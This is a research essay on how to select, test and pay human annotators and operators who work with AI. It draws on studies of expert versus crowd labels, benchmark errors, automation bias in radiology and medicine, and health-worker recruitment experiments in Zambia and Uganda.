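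To estimate that validity, Mercor would have to compare interview scores with the accuracy of the labels people later produce. The closest evidence comes from customer service. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after a month. The last two figures are close, so people who started were about as likely to stay whether a human or the AI had interviewed them. The AI seems to have interviewed at least as well as people did, but this may not carry over to annotation, where speaking clearly is a much smaller part of the job.

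Experts also need work that matches their expertise. The applicant who met Melvin had worked as a journalist and in content marketing. Her first project, writing model answers and criteria for them, suited that background, but it ended within days. Mercor then offered her work assessing chatbot conversations with people who were apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam, with an induction meeting 45 minutes after she signed. Even an excellent screen for writing ability doesn't show whether someone can judge language teaching.

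### What researchers report about their annotators

Academic papers disclose more than companies do, but they often omit what a reader needs to judge the labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

For 90.4% of the tasks, the researchers made clear how they had recruited annotators, and for 86.5% they made clear the annotators' level of expertise. Only 18.7% of the descriptions covered training, 24.0% covered language proficiency, and 34.1% included the annotators' instructions. If a paper finds that expert labels are better than crowd labels but doesn't describe training, the difference could be due to selection or to training.

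Reporting was worst where annotators judged the output of AI models, although papers often rest their main claims on those judgements. Reporting improved steadily until about 2021 and more slowly afterwards. A checklist that the field's main conferences introduced in 2022 made no clear difference. The percentages are approximate because a language model extracted the data. On a sample of 41 papers, the model matched the researchers' agreed answers about as well as individual researchers had matched one another. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation", which probably favours papers that describe their annotators well.

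### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

Giving experts and crowdworkers the same items directly measures what expertise adds. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

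That doesn't mean the crowdworkers were wrong on those pairs, because there is no answer key. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed half the time. A developer who pays one expert to label each item will therefore often get a label that a second expert would disagree with.

Both groups ranked the six chatbots in the dataset in the same order. Differences on single items largely cancel out in an average, so a developer who only wants to know which of a few models is best may not need experts. With more models, the gaps between them shrink, and Jha estimates an 86% probability that changing the annotators would move at least one model in a ranking of ten. Reward models learn from individual items, so they may benefit less from this cancelling, but Jha did not train any. He tested three language models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points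 more often than with the experts, so an AI judge's measured agreement with humans depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) trained models on labels from crowdworkers, students, a language model and an expert, all for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The easier task was to choose what a sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive or negative. The harder task also required marking the exact words that named the thing under review. The table gives results for one of the models, a version of Llama 3.1. Scores combine misses and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

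| Who labelled the training data | Agreement, easy task | Trained model, easy task | Agreement, hard task | Trained model, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79 | 85.6 | 32 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63 | 85.7 | 51 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97 | 84.9 | 90 | 66.2 |
| Expert | one person | 86.4 | one person | 71.5 |

Who labelled the data made little difference on the easy task. On the hard task, the expert's labels produced a model 6 points better than the crowdworkers' labels did, and the advantage ranged from 5 to 13 points across the four training methods. The language model's labels were almost perfectly consistent across five runs, but they were no better for training than the students' labels.

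The expert had several advantages besides expertise. The expert, a single doctoral student, had helped curate the original labels and now revised them, keeping about 93% unchanged, while the crowdworkers and students labeled from scratch. Two experienced annotators had made the test set and had agreed exactly which words to mark after repeated discussion. The expert followed the guidelines that came out of those discussions, so some of the measured advantage may reflect familiarity with those conventions.

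Two of the students labeled every category that a sentence did not mention as neutral, although the guidelines required leaving those categories unlabeled. Donhauser and colleagues then added a warning to the crowdworkers' screen. This may be why the crowdworkers agreed more than the students on the easy task. If so, the warning affected agreement more than the choice of annotators did.

The majority label from several crowdworkers can come close to an expert's. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, the researchers kept six of eight recruits after a qualification round. An expert then labelled 120 of the comments the crowdworkers had labelled, without seeing their answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of these comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers had been unanimous. A developer could therefore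 accept the unanimous labels and send only the split ones to the expert.

Crowdworkers did much worse when they had to check facts against a long passage than against a summary. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared crowdworkers with three graduate students who had settled their disagreements by discussion. The majority of three crowdworkers matched the students on 86.8% of questions about whether a summary contained a given fact. They matched on only 67.8% of questions about whether the source supported a sentence in the summary, and guessing could match on about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) matched the students on 98.1% of the first kind of question and 91.6% of the second.

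Similarly, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models agreed with the original human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. The 165 crowdworkers agreed with the coders consistently less, but they labelled only 20 texts.

*VisJudge-Bench* (2025) found the opposite for data visualisations. Crowdworkers' quality scores were closer to the experts' scores than to the crowd's own average. That can happen only if the experts usually rated near the middle of the crowd, so replacing crowdworkers with experts would have changed the scores little. The result would be weaker evidence if the experts had seen the crowd's scores before giving their own.

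Together, the studies suggest that expertise adds little when the categories are plain and several people vote, but a lot when annotators must follow detailed rules or check claims closely. But most of these comparisons use expert labels as the answer key, so the experts are right by definition. Finding out how often experts are wrong would require checking their labels against something else.

### Errors in test sets that experts made

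Programming offers such a check, because people can run the code. SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can repair real faults in software, and a repair counts as correct if the program then passes a set of automatic tests. In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 of its problems. Three developers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw. This removed about 68% of the problems, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

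In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of its own set. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 problems audited had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, partly because leading models had also seen some of the problems during training, which more skilled reviewers could not have prevented.

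The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so these problems were bound to include many of the flawed ones. The audit found about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not check the other 362 in this audit. Those may include problems whose tests accept wrong solutions, which an audit of frequent failures would tend to miss.

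A failure rate of at least 16% after three professional reviews is high. The developers mostly had to judge the tests by reading them. A test that is too narrow looks reasonable until someone writes a correct solution that it rejects, and AI models have since written many solutions. More experienced reviewers might have caught some of these flaws, but asking each reviewer to solve the problem independently would probably have caught more. For SWE-bench Pro (2025), Scale AI changed the procedure differently, by having people add missing requirements to vague problem descriptions.

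Even some of the best-qualified annotators make errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that research mathematicians write and other mathematicians review for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In June 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* presented a corrected version, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Both cases still required expertise. Crowdworkers could not have written the mathematics, and SWE-bench would have been worse without the software developers who removed two thirds of its problems. But a developer who relies on credentials and a single round of review should expect a substantial error rate, especially on difficult items, where few people can notice a mistake.

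### When the model is better than the judge

On some tasks the judges are now weaker than the models they judge. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Very few people could mark those answers without a key. The fact-checking results show that judges can also be weaker than the model on a task that needs no special knowledge.

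Suppose a model is right with probability *m* on a yes-or-no question and a judge is right with probability *j*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the judge is right is

*j*(1 − *m*) / [*j*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *j*)]

This is above one half only if *j* is greater than *m*. With the figures from Deng and colleagues, 91.6% for the model and 67.8% for the crowdworkers, the model is right in 84% of disagreements. Letting the crowdworkers overrule it would make the results worse.

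Crowdworkers' disagreements with the model can still help find its errors. Under the same assumptions, the model is wrong on 16% of the items where the crowdworkers disagree with it and on only 4% of the others. The disputed items are 35% of the total and contain 68% of the model's errors, so a developer could send just those to a specialist. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) describes a project that reversed the roles. Several language models checked existing human labels, and two experts reviewed only the labels the models disputed, without seeing either answer.

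All of this depends on judges making errors independently. Judges who see the model's answer first tend to adopt it, as the annotators in the tagging experiment did, and then they stop disagreeing in the cases that matter.

This also changes whom an employer should select. Suppose a model gets 8 of 100 items wrong. One judge makes the same 8 mistakes and is 92% accurate. Another spots 6 of the 8 errors but wrongly rejects 12 correct answers, and is 86% accurate. A qualification test that ranks applicants by accuracy would pick the first judge, who catches none of the model's errors. To find the second, the employer has to test applicants on mistakes the model has actually made. Invented mistakes may not be a good substitute, because some of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed found that AI annotators made fewer errors than people, but those errors were often harder to explain.

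Giving judges an easier question can help more than finding better judges. GPT-4o was right 52.9% of the time when it checked a summary against a whole book using an earlier method, and 91.6% of the time when given the relevant passage. Crowdworkers given the passage were right 67.8% of the time, so selection still matters when the question is easier.

Some of the work doesn't depend on whether the model or the expert is more accurate. For example, somebody has to decide what a good contract should protect against, even if a model can draft better contracts than most lawyers.

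## Whether an operator's skill predicts results with AI assistance

The operator who performs best with an AI may not be the one who gains most from it. Suppose one doctor gets 90% of diagnoses right alone and 92% with the software, while another improves from 70% to 85%. The second doctor gains far more, but patients are still safer with the first. A hospital with a vacancy should therefore hire the first doctor. If it already employs both and has only one software licence, it should perhaps give it to the second.

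The answers also affect how much selection matters. An employer's choice of operators would hardly matter if AI helped weak operators catch up with the best, but it would matter more than before if the best operators gained most.

### 140 radiologists with and without AI

In one experiment, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients and estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a broken rib. For some cases, they also saw an AI system's estimates.

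The experiment had two designs. In one, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases, half with AI and half without, and never saw the same case twice. In the other, 33 radiologists read each of their 60 cases four times, with and without AI and with and without the patient's clinical history. All the radiologists first had some training on the software and saw examples of its predictions.

The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability estimate and a reference probability, both on a scale from 0 to 100. A radiologist who says 30 when the reference is 10 has an error of 20. The gain from AI is the average error without it minus the average error with it.

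Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. Their gains from using AI ranged from −1.3 to 1.4 points, so the software made some of them worse. The half who gained most improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. These two averages are corrected for chance, which would otherwise exaggerate the differences between individuals.

A perfect test of who gains from AI would therefore show a difference of 0.83 points between the two halves. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools all failed to predict the overall gain, whether the researchers used them separately or together. The radiologists whom the combined model predicted would gain more gained 0.07 points, and those it predicted would gain less gained 0.09. Both figures are uncertain by about 0.3 points either way. If the two estimates are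 independent, the true difference could still be about half of what a perfect test would show, so the experiment is better evidence against a strong predictor than against a weak one.

Skill at reading X-rays without AI didn't significantly predict how much radiologists gained from AI either, but it did predict who was best with it. Radiologists with the lowest errors without AI had an average error of 8.0 points with it, compared with 14.9 for those with the highest. The same pattern held for most individual findings, though not for shoulder fractures or two lung conditions.

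The radiologists also differed more in unaided skill than in how much AI helped them. The middle half spanned about 2.0 points in error without AI, but only 0.8 points in gain from using it. So a hospital that hires the better unaided reader will usually get the better aided reader, even though it can't tell which of them the software will help more.

### How chance makes weak readers seem to gain most

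When researchers test radiologists without AI and then with it, those who scored lowest the first time are likely to improve most. Regression to the mean can account for much or all of this pattern, because people who do unusually badly on one test, partly through bad luck, tend to do better on the next even without AI.

Suppose a radiologist's true average error is *u* without AI and *a* with it. The measured errors are *u* + *e* and *a* + *f*, where *e* and *f* are the luck of the particular readings. The measured gain is then

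(*u* + *e*) − (*a* + *f*) = (*u* − *a*) + *e* − *f*

The same bad luck *e* raises both the measured error and the measured gain, so an unlucky radiologist looks weak and also looks very responsive to AI. Even if everybody's true gain is identical, a regression of measured gain on measured error will have a slope of

var(*e*) / [var(*u*) + var(*e*)]

If luck accounts for a third of the variance in measured error, the slope is about 0.33. A radiologist who looks 3 points worse than a colleague will then appear to gain 1 point more from the AI, although both gain the same amount.

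Measuring skill on one set of cases and the gain on another fixes this problem, because bad luck on the first set then doesn't affect the measured gain. The chest X-ray researchers ran the analysis both ways. When they used the same cases for both measurements, the slope was 0.357 after a correction for measurement error, and highly significant. It was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. A hospital that had run only the first analysis would have concluded that AI compensates for weak staff, and might have relaxed its hiring standards.

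Grouping doctors by seniority avoids this illusion, because a lucky or unlucky set of readings doesn't change how long someone has worked. But studies that do so are often too small to show who gains. *The virtual reference radiologist*, for example, found the greatest increases in correct diagnoses among radiologists with little experience. But across all the radiologists, AI raised the number of correct diagnoses only from 181 to 188 out of 240, an increase that could easily be chance and is too small to divide between experience levels. A meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast X-rays, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

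Seniority may predict who performs best with AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, compares junior and senior doctors by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a doctor reports a fracture when there is one, divided by the odds that they report one when there isn't. With AI assistance and the type of scan held constant, the juniors' ratio was about 11 times lower. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 59 times, and the difference wasn't significant without the adjustment for scan type, so this is weak evidence. It is consistent with the chest X-ray experiment, in which AI didn't remove the existing differences between readers.

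### The AI's own errors

How far the AI was from the reference probability predicted its effect on radiologists much better than anything about the radiologists did.

| AI's error | Average change in radiologists' error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 lower |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 higher |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 higher |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 higher |
| Over 80 | 16.8 higher |

The last row covers only 371 predictions, compared with 176,130 in the first, so the typical radiologist rarely saw a prediction this bad. But these are the cases in which a hospital most needs the radiologist to disagree with the AI, and on average the radiologists moved far towards the wrong answer.

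The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists' errors rose by about 3 to 5 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 60 points too high, but fell by 2 to 3 points when it was too low by the same amount. This is possibly because the radiologists tended to overrate findings that were mostly absent, so a low figure corrected them even when it was itself too low. The experiment can't confirm this, because it used the AI's real errors rather than randomly assigned ones. Large AI errors did more harm than small ones for some findings but not all, and for bacterial pneumonia the trend was reversed.

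If an employer tests applicants with an AI that is nearly always right, the test measures how they perform under the conditions in the first row of the table. Applicants who do equally well there may differ greatly in the last row.

### When people with AI beat the better of the two

A stricter test than comparing people's results with and without AI is whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. If they don't, an employer could use only the better one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

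People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

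| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. A rough calculation fits this idea. If people and AI make errors independently, exactly one of them is right on about 48% of the hotel reviews and 36% of the birds. Assuming that people kept the answers on which both were right, they must have chosen correctly in about 60% of these split cases for the reviews and 86% for the birds. For the reviews, always following the AI would have been right in 69% of the split cases, so the participants did worse by using their own judgement.

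This comparison is between different tasks, not between better and worse people on the same task, so it doesn't establish that an employer should hire people who can beat the AI, although that may be right. Birds may be easier to check than reviews, because a person can look at the beak again, while a well-written fake review contains little to check. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared types of participant, such as crowdworkers and experts, they found no significant difference in how well people and AI performed together.

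Hiring also has limits when the AI is clearly better than every applicant. A more skilled operator will probably lose less of the AI's advantage, but the two together may still do worse than the AI alone. Giving people and AI separate parts of the task could help more. In 2024 this was mostly a guess, because only three of the experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average benefit wasn't significant.

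Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update by the same researchers that covers generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results, and found much the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

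The update differs from the earlier analysis on two points that matter to employers. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, and human-AI combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. But the researchers tested many study characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with crowdworkers probably differ from the rest in other ways, since crowdworkers may have had easier tasks or less reason to try hard. These results are worth testing in experiments but are too weak to base a hiring policy on.

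The averages also cover ordinary performance, including speed and quality, on the tasks researchers chose. A hospital or an army may care more about rare, disastrous errors. An operator who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents one catastrophe could still be worth having, and neither meta-analysis measures that benefit.

### Knowledge of AI and over-reliance

Knowledge of AI might protect people from a mistaken AI, even if skill at the task doesn't. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

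Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and experts would fall in between. They combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. According to their model, people with the lowest scores switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middle scores and 16% for people with the highest.

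The evidence for the fall at the top of the index is weaker than it looks. The published coefficients give a 16% chance of switching at an index of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, where they give about 19%. By this estimate, the people who knew most about AI were about as likely to switch as those who knew nothing. The sample also included very few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants got both quiz questions right.

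Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice is using the AI properly, so switching doesn't by itself show over-reliance. People who got every practice question right switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Some of the difference may reflect better judgement, but people who are usually right also have fewer mistakes to correct.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original nine countries. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

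The study can't separate the effects of West Point's admissions and its teaching, which includes courses on AI, on this large difference. The public also took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT had made most people familiar with AI's mistakes, while the cadets took it in 2025. Unlike the cadets, most of the comparison group lived outside the United States. Cadets may also have taken a military task more seriously.

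Neither the AI background index nor accuracy in the practice rounds was significantly related to following wrong advice once the analysis accounted for each person's group. The accuracy score was a crude measure of skill because it was based on only five practice questions, so a longer test might have predicted more. Employers still have little reason to choose operators by a quiz about AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44% and 45% of trials, respectively). This comparison is hard to interpret because they seem to have counted a rejection whenever a person kept their original answer after correct advice, even if the advice agreed with that answer. The cadets' analysis covers 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if it included every easy trial with AI advice. In many of those trials, the advice must have agreed with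 the cadet's first answer.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

The public in these experiments had no training with the AI and nothing at stake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

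Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received faulty ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with faulty ones. The recommendations were optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

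The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those was about 28 points, which is severe for people who had just learned to be critical of AI. But the trial randomised the recommendations and not the course, so it doesn't show that the course was useless, and untrained doctors might have lost more.

Nor could the trial reliably identify doctors who resist wrong advice. Three faulty cases per doctor are too few to tell resistance from luck.

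*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In it, 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with the model's recommendations, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

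This is an effect of the design, because doctors were randomly assigned to get the traffic light. It suggests that a hospital could recover perhaps half of the loss in the first trial without hiring anyone new, although the trials used different models and different doctors. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other language models can often recognise such errors. When a model makes a mistake of its own, the others may well make the same one, and the traffic light would then be green.

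### Skill lost through AI use

If unaided skill predicts performance with AI, employers need operators to keep that skill. Operators who rely on AI may get less practice at finding things themselves, so staff whom a hospital chose for their skill could slowly lose it.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Once the centres had the AI, the examination date determined whether doctors used it, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

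In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, so a lack of basic training is unlikely to explain the drop.

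The main objection is that the study compares two periods, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed between them. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, such as whether they had symptoms.

The later examinations with AI give this objection some support. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%. If doctors had only lost unaided skill, AI should have made up for some or all of the loss, perhaps more, since it is meant to raise detection. A heavier workload or different patients would lower detection both with and without AI. But the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough that it could be due to chance, so this evidence is not conclusive.

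Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors who are used to alerts may search less actively on a day without AI, and a reminder might be enough to correct that, whereas lost skill would take practice to restore. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could introduce AI for randomly chosen doctors first, then test everyone without it under the same workload, reminding half of each group to search actively. The Polish study is a good reason to worry and to check the unaided skill of existing staff as well as applicants, but it doesn't show whether skill declines or how fast.

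### Which skills to select for

The simplest and best-supported test is to have applicants do the job's own task without AI, on cases with trustworthy answers. In the chest X-ray experiment, performance without AI predicted who would do best with it. CV details and general knowledge of AI are poor substitutes for this test.

Selecting people for how much they gain from AI is much less practical, even if the employer measures the gain directly. The gain is the difference between two scores, so it contains the luck of both, and people differ less in gain than in skill. The spreads in the chest X-ray experiment, 1.95 points for skill and 0.80 for gain, give an idea of the cost. If they reflect real differences and luck affects both scores equally and independently, an employer needs

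2 × (1.95 / 0.80)² ≈ 12

times as many cases, both with and without AI, to rank applicants by gain as reliably as by skill. A test of 30 cases would become one of 360 with AI and another 360 without. That might be reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software for a hundred radiologists, whose results it could average, but hardly for a single vacancy.

An employer can test how well applicants perform with the AI, which is what the job requires, without measuring how much it improves their performance. As when hiring people to check a model's answers, the test has to include enough of the software's real mistakes. It should also score following wrong advice and rejecting right advice separately. No study described here has shown that such a test predicts errors at work months later, but it does measure the behaviour that lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan by 14 points,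 which a reading test without AI can't do.

If the AI is already more accurate than the best applicants, the employer has to decide which cases or parts of the task people should handle before choosing which skills to test.

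## Motivation, pay and the freedom to object

People who pass every skills test can still do poor work because they don't try, or can notice a failure and say nothing. Motivation affects who applies for a job, how hard they work once hired, and whether they report or override a failure when they could lose something by doing so.

### Career posters in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government created the civil-service job of community health assistant, which mainly involves visiting rural households and referring people to clinics. Officials worried that the prospect of a career would attract people who cared more about promotion than about their villages. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested this during the recruitment drive.

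The researchers divided 48 districts at random into two groups. Posters in one group advertised a route to better-paid jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. Posters in the other read, "Want to serve your community?" The entry requirements were the same. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied. To check this, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming possible benefits of the job. Before training, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others did. After training, the two groups answered alike.

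The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results (24.8 points on average, compared with 23.3). These applicants also scored slightly lower on a measure of concern for the community, although that difference could be due to chance and did not appear among the best-qualified applicants. Ashraf and colleagues explain that able people can usually earn more elsewhere, so those who apply for a village health job probably care about the work. Hiring panels mostly chose from the best-qualified applicants. The people hired in the career districts had better exam results than those hired elsewhere and the same average concern for the community.

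Over 18 months, recruits from the career districts made an average of 94 more household visits each than the others, who averaged 319. They made these 29% more visits in about the same working hours. Births at health centres rose by 30%. The share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points lower than the 21% in the other districts, but this estimate is less certain.

The workers reported their own visits by text message, so ambitious recruits might simply have reported more. However, clinic records and a household survey broadly supported the counts. The advantage also stayed at about 30 visits, even as the visits reported by recruits from the community districts fell from 167 in their first six months to 60 in their last six, perhaps partly because of broken phones and the rainy season. In relative terms, the advantage grew from 20% to 51%.

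Exam results, ambition and other measured traits explained only 44% of the difference in visits. An employer who had kept the community poster and raised the exam requirement would therefore probably have missed much of the gain. Some of the difference could also have arisen because people who had applied to serve their neighbours were disappointed to learn that the job was a career. Only 4% of them left during training, but others could have stayed and done less work because they were disappointed.

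### Advertised earnings in Uganda

In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) found nearly the opposite for a similar job in Uganda. BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation, recruits women as health promoters in their own villages. They are unpaid for visiting households and checking on pregnant women, but they earn a margin on goods they sell, such as soap and cooking oil.

Promoters' earnings vary widely, so BRAC could describe the same job in very different ways. In each of 315 communities, the leaflet gave one of three figures, chosen at random: the highest monthly earnings among existing promoters (200,000 Ugandan shillings, or about $59), the average (30,000) or the lowest (7,000). The actual terms were the same everywhere.

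J-PAL's summary *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that about three women applied for each vacancy when the leaflet gave the highest earnings figure, and two when it gave the lowest. The extra applicants were less committed to the social side of the job. In the version of the study in Deserranno's *Essays in Development* (2020), women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure rather than the lowest. The women BRAC hired with the highest figure also gave 55% less when they could donate privately to a health charity.

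Recruits who had seen the highest figure were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years than those who had seen the lowest. They also carried out fewer checks on women before and after birth. Selection doesn't fully explain these differences, because many of the women had expected far more money than they got. The researchers in Rwanda had paid their teachers compensation to avoid this problem. When Deserranno adjusted for recruits' donations and past volunteering, the gap in quitting shrank by 40%. The rest could come from disappointment, or from differences between the women that these two measures missed.

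### How both results can be true

Deserranno argues that applicants also use advertised pay to judge what kind of job it is. Zambians knew their government and could see that a health assistant's work was health care, so the promise of promotion didn't change their idea of the job. The Ugandan villages had never had a BRAC health promoter, and high advertised earnings made the job look like selling. In a separate survey, 40% of women who read the leaflet with the lowest earnings figure thought promoters worked mainly for private goals such as earning money, compared with 47% of those who read the leaflet with the highest.

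The Zambian panels also had more choice, interviewing an average of 4.7 applicants for each post, while BRAC had two or three. If the Zambian panels had picked at random, the career recruits would have shown slightly less concern for the community than the others. BRAC's candidates also had similar levels of education, so a higher pay figure may not have brought in more capable people to make up for the lost commitment. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

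Ashraf and colleagues expect their result to hold elsewhere only if everyone knows that the work has social value, the people hiring can recognise ability, and able people could earn more in other jobs. Annotation often fails the first condition. One contractor Mint describes applied to Mercor for a job advertised as video editing, but ended up captioning clips and rating AI-generated videos. She joked that she was training AI to take her job. The third condition is also doubtful when many applicants are professionals who have lost their jobs and can't find others. A high hourly rate may then attract able people who don't care whether the labels are right.

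Changing who applies doesn't always help. In an experiment with agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone, community monitoring and financial incentives made a difference, but the recruitment measures brought no clear benefit (Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*).

### What money does to effort

Paying people more once they have the job may get more work out of them without making it more accurate. In Winter Mason and Duncan Watts's *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk put traffic-camera images in chronological order for different rates of pay. Those who earned more per task completed more tasks but were no more accurate. This is unsurprising, since payment per task rewards speed.

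Paying for accuracy can work better. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks, such as proofreading, but not on others. They concluded that a bonus helps only if more effort leads to better work. A second reading helps a proofreader find more mistakes, but a second look may not help an annotator who can't recognise a faint bleed. The bonus also had to be large enough for workers to notice.

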